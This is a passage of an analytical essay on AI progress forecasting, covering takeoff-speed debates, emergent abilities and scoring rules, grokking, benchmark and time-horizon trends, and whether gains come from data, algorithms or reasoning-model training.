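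He put the risk of irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He sounded more alarmed in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. On Patel's podcast *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives his timelines three years earlier as "40% by 2040, 15% by 2030", possibly for a somewhat different milestone.

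Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth". In context, he was talking about how people would manage the transition, which he had just said they would probably need to slow down, not about a jump in what AI can do. He still describes continuous progress, through a series of improvements that each speed up the next, in an industry that many companies are watching closely. Mowshowitz found the world Christiano described remarkably close to what he might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing.

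Christiano's best evidence for fast AI progress was a surge of mathematical results in October 2026, which he thought surpassed the previous decade's. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if machine learning research saw a similar surge. He acknowledged that the field was messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but it was also getting more attention and money. But a surge in results doesn't require a jump in ability. When models are almost able to solve many open problems, a modest improvement can let them solve many at once.

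So Christiano has shortened his timescale but still expects continuous progress. His economic prediction is harder to defend, because world output hasn't come near to doubling over the past four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition, even if every model had been only slightly better than the last. Yudkowsky would have been right that there would be little economic warning, and Christiano would have been right that the technology would improve step by step.

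In this scenario, AI needs to master only one profession, AI research, before the rest follow. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses a distinction from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, between a system that can take over AI research and one that could automate all white-collar work. He expects the first to lead quickly to the second. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel also expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. Under both forecasts, superintelligence could arrive while most lawyers and accountants still have jobs that no AI can fully do.

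Christiano also argued on the podcast that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with or control. This is less plausible for skills that depend on the outside world, such as running a hospital or winning an election, because a data centre offers few realistic ways to practise them. If AI has to learn such skills through real use, it will do a lot of paid work before it becomes generally superhuman, which makes it more likely that AI services will come first.

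Researchers who take a sudden jump to generality seriously disagree about how likely it is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would give AI services more than a decade to spread through skilled work.

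## Do abilities and trends jump?

Yudkowsky and Christiano drew mostly on evolution, economics and a few cases such as Go when they argued about sudden jumps in AI progress. Researchers have since measured much of what they disagreed about, both in single abilities and in overall trends. A large jump in a single ability often barely shows in the overall trend.

### Abrupt abilities and the way tests score them

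Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of abrupt gains in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They plotted models' scores against the computing used to train them. On many tasks, scores stayed at chance level across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but Google's much larger PaLM performed better than chance. Wei and colleagues thought nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, developers can't know what their next model will be able to do, and it might acquire most of a profession's skills at once.

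Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92% of the abrupt gains on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, such as for each correct digit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to appear abruptly in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

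Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model must get all 30 steps of a task right and has the same chance p of getting each one right. If errors are independent, its chance of finishing the task is p³⁰. The last column below gives the length, in steps, of a task the model would finish half the time, ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 30-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
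| 90% | 4% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 21% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 74% | about 69 steps |

A test that counted only finished tasks would show a model going from useless to fairly good, while a test of single steps would show a gain of nine percentage points. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, so if developers keep cutting errors by a constant proportion, that length grows exponentially.

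The harsh rule is often the right one for judging whether AI can replace workers, although the Stanford reply is sometimes taken to mean that emergent abilities are unreal. A client who orders a contract gets little from 29 sound clauses if the thirtieth makes it void. A modest improvement could therefore be enough for AI to do a job it couldn't do before, but somebody who measures accuracy per step can see this coming. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, while one that misunderstands the task will get most steps wrong.

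Some abrupt gains also remain when the scoring rule changes. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained language models of several sizes and compared them by their average error in predicting text. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until this error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. The level was about the same for large and small models.

### Sudden learning inside a smooth curve

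The clearest case of sudden learning comes from very small networks. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. The network memorised the training examples almost perfectly within about a thousand steps but still failed on the rest of the table. The researchers kept training it, and after roughly a million steps it began to get the unseen examples right as well. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

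Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed such a network and found that it had learned to add by turning numbers into waves and combining them with trigonometric identities. This mechanism formed gradually while the network still appeared to be memorising, and test scores rose sharply only once the network discarded the memorised answers. With the right measurement, the researchers could track progress well before the jump. But they worked out what to measure only after they understood the solution, and nobody yet understands large language models that well. Grokking also usually needs many passes over a small set of examples, whereas language models see most of their text only a few times.

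Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT explain in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) how many sudden gains could produce a smooth total. They suppose that what a network can learn consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with a great deal of text and others with very little, and the network learns the most useful first. If the usefulness of the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), the error that remains after n skills is

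remaining error ∝ Σ (k > n) k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

This is a smooth power law, like the ones researchers find when they train larger language models. When a network has n skills, learning one more removes only about α/n of the remaining error. For language models α is roughly 0.1, so a network with 1,000 skills that learned another would reduce its remaining error by one part in 10,000, which is too little to notice on a graph.

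Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that learned hundreds of artificial tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task abruptly while their average error fell smoothly. In real language models, the error on some words fell suddenly at a particular model size, but on many others it fell gradually, perhaps because several skills contribute to predicting the same word.

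If the model is even roughly right, a smooth fall in average error is weak evidence against sudden gains in economically important skills. The error weights each skill by how often it helps predict text, not by how much employers value it. Noticing that a client has left something out may help predict very few sentences on the internet yet be necessary in half of a lawyer's cases, so a language model could acquire this ability without any visible change in its training curve.

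### Whether anyone can predict an emergent ability

Late in 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when abilities would appear. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual. In some cases they could use the size of this shift to predict whether a model with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without the extra training. This warning is useful but short, because leading developers can increase their computing fourfold in about a year.

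A 2025 experiment by Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that chance also plays a part in apparent jumps. They trained small networks of several sizes many times each, with different random starting values, on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training examples. At some sizes, most networks either learned the general method or clearly failed to, with few in between. The chance of success rose fairly smoothly with size. A developer usually trains its largest model only once, so it sees just one of the possible outcomes, and a gradual change in the odds can look like a sudden jump between two model sizes.

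Also in 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed attempts to predict models' scores on particular tasks from their average error in predicting text. A simple relationship fitted well in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment could make it disappear. So although the average error is predictable, this method doesn't predict most particular abilities.

An example from 2026 shows how wrong such a forecast can be. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what OpenAI's model can do when it has to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had earlier used data from 2019 to April 2026 to make a median forecast that models could exceed a seven-minute time horizon by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's result was in line with a 30-minute horizon within months of their last data point.

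Astra was more than three years ahead of the researchers' own forecast. The gains were largest on puzzles and other tasks that need several steps of reasoning in sequence. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, described Astra at its launch as "lightly looped", which normally means the network runs some of its layers more than once. Repeating layers would help with such tasks, so a design change is a plausible cause of the gains. Astra's lead on general measures of ability was much smaller.

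### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts based its doubts about a sudden arrival of AGI mainly on the record of other technologies. Its researchers measure jumps in years of earlier progress, which requires judging how the earlier trend would have continued. A 2007 advance in computer chess, for example, equaled a little over five years of progress. They exclude measures that start from zero, because every invention creates one. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. The number of AGI systems will jump in the same way when the first one is built, whether AI improved suddenly or gradually.

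An early version of the research had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 AI Impacts had examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress on some measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the first nuclear weapons and a ceramic that became superconducting at a record temperature in 1987. Large jumps are probably less common than these counts suggest, because the researchers chose many of the trends on the suspicion that they contained a jump. Even so, most of the trends covered decades or centuries without one.

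The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. This supports Christiano's reading of the Manhattan Project. AI test scores could likewise jump while the cost of an hour of skilled work falls steadily.

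AI Impacts also said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Astra's ability to answer without written reasoning probably doesn't qualify, because developers had concentrated on models that write out their reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to as high as 99.9% within months, but the test was so new that there was no earlier trend to compare them with.

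*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, relies on "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities won't make large jumps while inputs such as computing and research effort increase fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues argue that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, its developers would almost certainly have missed some serious problem. They judge that AI progress "does not appear to be this discontinuous", so developers can test their methods on each generation of models before the next.

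Shah and colleagues explicitly set no limit on how fast AI could progress in calendar time, because they think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development. DeepMind's assumption could therefore hold even if no intermediate system was in use long enough to replace workers.

### Recent jumps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is useful for measuring jumps because no one test dominates it. Epoch set two points on the scale, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The index is based on the idea that a model's chance of passing a test item depends on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

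chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. As general ability, θ, rises steadily, the score on any one test stays near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off near 100%, so scores on individual tests can appear to jump.

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, followed this pattern in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the hardest tier, while Fable 5 scored 88%. On the index, Fable 5 was only 12.5 points ahead of Opus 4.5, or about 11 months of progress at the usual rate. Astra then scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which left little room for higher scores. Other abilities improved much less. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI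 reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The latest large step came in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169, which it shared with Claude Opus 5.5 according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A step of five points is worth

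5 / 14 ≈ 0.36 years

or a little over four months. But some of this progress was due anyway. Astra was out by 3 September, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as Deutscher reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (2026). In those 67 days the trend would have added about 2.6 points. The remaining 2.4 points are worth roughly two months.

Even two months may be more than the data can support. Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about three points either way. If the errors for two models were independent, the interval for the difference between them would extend more than four points either way, which is larger than the part of the step that needs explaining.

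Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare Fable 5.2 with the trend for reasoning models released before Astra and find that it scored higher than predicted. Epoch's line, fitted to models up to June, predicts a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the interval. Most of that lead predated Fable 5.2, since Astra was already about three months ahead in September.

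Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, the best score rose by 11.5 points, about twice the trend rate. Several models contributed to the rise, including Fable 5.1 with a score of 166, so it looks less like a jump caused by one model and might be the start of a steeper trend. Five months is too short to distinguish a steeper trend from a run of good releases.

### A jump or a steeper slope

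A jump adds progress once, after which the old rate resumes, while a steeper slope adds more progress every year. The arrival of reasoning models seems to have brought both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models worked best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models.

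Epoch's later data allow a comparison between the initial jump and the steeper slope that followed. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models began about 4.7 points above the line for other models, which had been rising by about six points a year. The jump therefore equaled roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. If the old line had continued, it would have been about 20 points below the new one two years later. The initial jump accounts for less than a quarter of that difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

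Estimates of the change depend on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration on the index in April 2024, several months before any reasoning model came out, and a 40% acceleration in time horizons that October. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit the data nearly as well as two straight lines. The fourth measure in the 2026 report showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools.

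GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump than the first reasoning models. It scored 126 on the index, while the versions of GPT-3.5 that Epoch AI tested scored between 113 and 118. At six points a year, that gap equals between one and a little over two years of progress. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, whereas no later model has led for much more than three months. A year's lead is important in business, but it is much shorter than the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large discontinuity.

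### The time-horizon trend and its error bars

Time horizons have a more natural unit than index points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, most of which skilled people have also attempted, and fits a curve to how the models' success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

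From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. It has grown faster since. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis of METR's results, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or about sevenfold growth a year (fivefold to ninefold). The true uncertainty is wider because the analysis treats the human times as exact. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow down in 2026 or 2027.

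The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people completing only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it estimated the other times. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task took more than 30 hours and that the intervals often extend by a factor of two either way. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of two is 4.3 months of progress, so METR could easily miss a jump of that size or report one that didn't happen.

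Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached a horizon of about 12 hours two and a half months after its predecessor, Opus 4.5, reached about five hours and 20 minutes. That is nearly 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the trend rate, so the time elapsed accounts for only half of the gain. But 12 hours was about the upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5, so there may have been no jump at all. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The same person had earlier forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, and Opus 4.6 came close to 15 hours by February.

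In May 2026 METR added a time-horizon reading for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Later models are probably beyond that limit, so the trend is well measured only until about the start of 2026. This gap is serious because the index rose unusually fast in the second half of the year, and time-horizon readings would have been a useful check on that rise.

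The data also don't settle the shape of the curve. METR preferred an exponential to a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date, but it compared them using models released up to March 2025. According to the independent analysis, the results since then fit several trajectories about equally well, and those trajectories give very different dates for when horizons will reach a month or a year.

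### Reading the order of arrival from a smooth trend

On the broad measures, the clearest recent jump came with reasoning models and was equal to nine months of progress. Even GPT-4's lead was equal to only a year or two. If jumps stay this small, general superhuman AI probably won't appear while the best existing systems are still far below it, and systems of intermediate ability will come first. This is evidence against the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's view. It isn't strong evidence for or against Byrnes's view, because a new learning method would have no effect on scores until someone invented it.

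A smooth trend also doesn't show where the milestones are. Suppose a model needs a score of 190 to do most skilled jobs and 204 to be generally superhuman. The gap would be one year at 14 points a year, and about six months at the pace of June to November 2026. If the second milestone were at 260, the gap would be five years at 14 points a year. Nobody knows the real scores, and there may be no fixed ones, because two models with the same score can have different weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

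The unevenness of AI gives a better clue to the length of the gap. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose that AI's horizon in a typical skilled field is 100 times its horizon in its weakest field, and that both double every 4.3 months. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so

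6.6 × 4.3 months ≈ 29 months

The weakest field would reach any given level almost two and a half years after the typical one, or nearly four years after it if the doubling time were seven months. During that gap, AI could do much of the work in most skilled fields without being generally superhuman, as the services-first claim predicts.

This estimate assumes that weak fields improve as fast as strong ones, and they may not. Epoch found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. If the weakest field still doubles only every seven months, it will take nearly four years to reach the typical field's current level, and the typical field will have moved further ahead by then.

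## Has progress come from data or from algorithms?

Smooth trends in test scores don't show what is driving the improvement. Ngo expected data and engineering to automate most skilled jobs, but thought general intelligence would need new algorithms. If new algorithms have produced most of AI's progress at skilled work, the first claim looks doubtful. If better data has, the first claim looks right, but anyone who believes the second has to explain why better data would stop producing progress before AI becomes general.

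### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same score with an eighth of the computing, it is eight times as efficient.

Suppose a company's old model took one unit of computing to train and scored 50 on a test. Its new model took ten units and scores 70. To find out why the score rose, the company works out how much computing other combinations of method and data would have needed to reach 70.

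| Learning method | Data | Computing needed to score 70 |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 80 units |
| old | new | 20 units |
| new | new | 10 units |

Better data cut the computing requirement by a factor of four, and the better method halved it. The company also used ten times as much computing, so the combined gain was 10 × 4 × 2 = 80-fold. Measured in doublings, computing contributed a little over half of the gain, data about a third and the method about a sixth.

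Outsiders can rarely fill in the middle row. They see that ten units did the work of 80 and call the factor of eight "algorithmic progress", although most of it came from data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after they account for other inputs.

The best-known estimate of this kind is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of text it trained on and its date. The computing needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, this had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much computing. The computing actually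 used grew about a million-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to that growth. They acknowledge that their formula can't distinguish better data from methods that learn more from the same data.

### One invention that paid off more each year

A factor of 22,000 is hard to reconcile with the measured effects of individual innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind it. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. A newer way of encoding word order, for example, improved it by 44%.

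The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates suggested that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network common in language modelling before the Transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for innovations they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of less than 100 times at this scale.

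They found most of the missing progress by training both kinds of network at a range of sizes. As computing increases, the part of a network's error that training can remove falls as a power of the computing. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. If C is the computing spent on an LSTM, the number of times less that a Transformer needs to match it grows as

advantage ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

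Every tenfold increase in computing therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. By extrapolation, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352 at the training budgets of 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computing between bigger models and more text, was worth a factor of 3.7, and everything else in the calculation 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, within a factor of seven of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla scaling for 16%.

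The extrapolation is long, since 2023 budgets were at least 10,000 times larger than those of the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000. The list of innovations that depend on scale may also be too short. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work on "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its gain as a constant factor of two, but the later studies estimated seven or even 20 for large models, with the gain still rising with scale.

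If this account is roughly right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new algorithms was one invention from 2017 becoming more valuable as companies bought more computers. That partly supports Ngo, because it means the algorithms that matter most are rare. But it also makes the change he describes in what drives progress less distinct, because the gains came through years of engineering and spending after the invention. Because such methods can look unremarkable in small experiments, researchers may already have published the one needed for general intelligence without anyone noticing.

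### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which is far better despite having nearly the same architecture and training methods. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic text, including maths, programming, and questions and answers, aimed at the skills that developers test. Companies that supply such data have grown quickly, and Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. Much of that money goes to doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and show how they would answer them.

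Millidge admitted that he had little detailed evidence and proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same amount of compute. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models using combinations of published recipes and text datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

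These gains overlap too. Multiplied together, they make 44, but when Patel and Han changed both the data and the recipe, efficiency rose by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If each separate figure describes a change to an otherwise unaltered 2019 system, adding the new data first leaves a factor of only 1.25 for the recipe, while adding the recipe first leaves about four for the data. Data contributes more in either case, but its share depends heavily on the order.

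The result seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who explained most of the progress without data, but the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and training on carefully chosen maths problems does little to help a model predict ordinary web pages. Patel and Han measured answers to questions, which better data can improve a great deal. Their measure is more relevant to automation, because employers care about tasks, but it is also easier to inflate. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that AI companies commonly pay for training data that looks practically identical to popular tests, which can raise a model's scores more than its ability to do the job.

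A more serious objection is that Patel and Han's models were tiny. Their largest training runs used about two million times less computing than GPT-4's. A small model can't hold much, so it gains a lot from the removal of poor text, whereas a large one can absorb that text and still learn from the good parts. Forethought cites one study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough computing. Patel and Han also point out that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory. An experiment with small models can't show that benefit. On the other hand, they tested only different selections of web text, and left out the expert-written and artificial data that Millidge considers so important.

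A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that this reduction combines a factor of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware, and eight from better data. He presents these figures as plausible guesses. They fit his wider estimate that new learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and its correct tuning, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

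Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but that neither explanation fully fits the evidence. It notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

Millidge thought the reliance on data was a reason to expect AGI later. If companies must pay experts to cover every skill, he argued, models "still lack the critical core of learning" that an AGI needs. But the same process could automate many jobs. A company can find a valuable skill that its model lacks, buy or create data for that skill, and train the next model on it. This is close to the mechanism Ngo proposed in 2019, except that the skills accumulate in one general model instead of in a separate system for each profession.

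### Reasoning models as a test case

The experiments above leave out the biggest recent change, the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train these by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects.

The model makes several attempts at each problem and writes out its reasoning. A program marks the answers, and the training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. A common method compares each attempt's mark with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25, so the successful ones score +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Once the model is in use, it also uses far more computing to work through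 a question before it answers.

There is a good case for calling this an algorithmic advance. Earlier language models got most of their knowledge by imitating text, whereas this training rewards any reasoning that leads to the right answer, even if nobody has written it down. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some maths and science tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the computing power in training. Millidge, who argues that most progress has come from data, names this kind of training as the main exception.

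But reinforcement learning is decades old, and DeepMind had used it for AlphaGo. Millidge argues that it began to work for language models largely because better data had made them good enough to succeed sometimes by chance. If every attempt fails, as in the example of eight failures, there is nothing to reinforce. Epoch AI thinks the same training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Reinforcement learning also takes a great deal of data and engineering, because it needs a large supply of problems. Companies now build detailed copies of websites and other software for models to practise in.

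Researchers also disagree about whether the training creates abilities or only brings out existing ones. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that untrained models could solve as many problems as trained ones if they had enough attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success on a single attempt from 1% to 50% and barely change the result over 256. On this view, the ability was already there and the training made it reliable.

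Later experiments weaken that conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that improving at the separate steps of a problem can make the whole problem solvable. If a problem has ten steps, raising accuracy on each from 50% to 90% raises the chance of getting them all right from about one in a thousand to one in three. Training can therefore make a practically unsolvable problem solvable without teaching the model any step it couldn't already do.

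Reasoning training probably counts as an algorithmic advance under the usual definition, because it changed how models learn and gave them abilities that more text alone had not. But the method was old and became useful once models and training problems were good enough, which isn't what people usually mean by a breakthrough. Whether it was an algorithmic advance or engineering, it poses a problem for Ngo's view. The training made AI much better at programming, so if it was an algorithmic advance, data and engineering alone weren't enough for one of the main skilled jobs. If it was engineering, then engineering also produced much of the recent progress on tests of general reasoning.

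### How far the training carries over

The gap between services and general superhuman AI also depends on how well this training works beyond the tasks it covers. If a model improves only at what it practises, companies will have to automate one kind of work after another, and full generality could take much longer. If practice in a few fields makes it better at everything, the gap could be short.

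Early results from mathematics were mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on maths with reinforcement learning improved more in other subjects than models trained to imitate worked solutions. Some of the models it examined didn't improve in other subjects at all.

The results for agents, which have to act over many steps, were more discouraging. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models in one of five simulated settings at a time, including online shopping, household chores and a crafting game, then tested them in all five. The two models' scores rose by an average of 51 and 41 points in the setting where they had trained, but by only about three points in the others. Sometimes scores in the other settings fell, as when the larger model's shopping score dropped from 29 to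 10 after it trained in a simple grid world.

Within one setting, skills learned on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60 points. Similarly, an AI that practises on simple insurance claims may also learn to handle difficult ones, as long as both involve the same software and kinds of information.

A model can score well on a task and still have a fragile skill. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model short programs that transform strings of digits and asked it to find inputs that would produce a given output. After training, it solved about 90% of such problems, even with unfamiliar programs, usually by working backwards from the output. On harder versions, it often guessed whole strings instead. Accuracy fell to 6% when the input and output had different lengths,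 which had never happened in training.

Pang and Wang then mixed in problems that had only one possible answer. These were less like the hard test problems, but they encouraged the model to work backwards. It then did so much more often on the hard problems, and its accuracy on them improved substantially. Greater variety has also helped in more practical training. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), practice on a wide range of artificial agent tasks improved the Chinese company's model on three benchmarks, while practice only on programming and search did not.

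Work without a definite right answer is a harder case. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with an automatic checker and training with a reward model, a second AI that judges the quality of an answer. Training on ordinary conversations with the reward model improved maths and programming almost as much as training on maths with a checker. But models trained with a checker soon stopped improving on open-ended requests, whatever the prompts. Lawyers and managers do a lot of open-ended work, which suggests their jobs will take longer to automate than programming. However, the experiments covered only single replies from models that weren't using extended reasoning.

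Most of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the results may differ at larger scale. *LUMOS* (2026) found that reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation on unfamiliar problems shrank as models grew, though the problems were mostly school maths, on which the larger model already did well. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) links successful transfer to how much text about a field a model has already been trained on, which would favour large models with broad training.

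*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Anthropic didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities came from training in programming, reasoning and working independently. But finding vulnerabilities is close to programming, so this is weak evidence about whether the same training would help with nursing or negotiation. Companies also keep most of their training data secret, and Forethought notes that nobody has publicly proposed a clear way to measure how far such training generalises.

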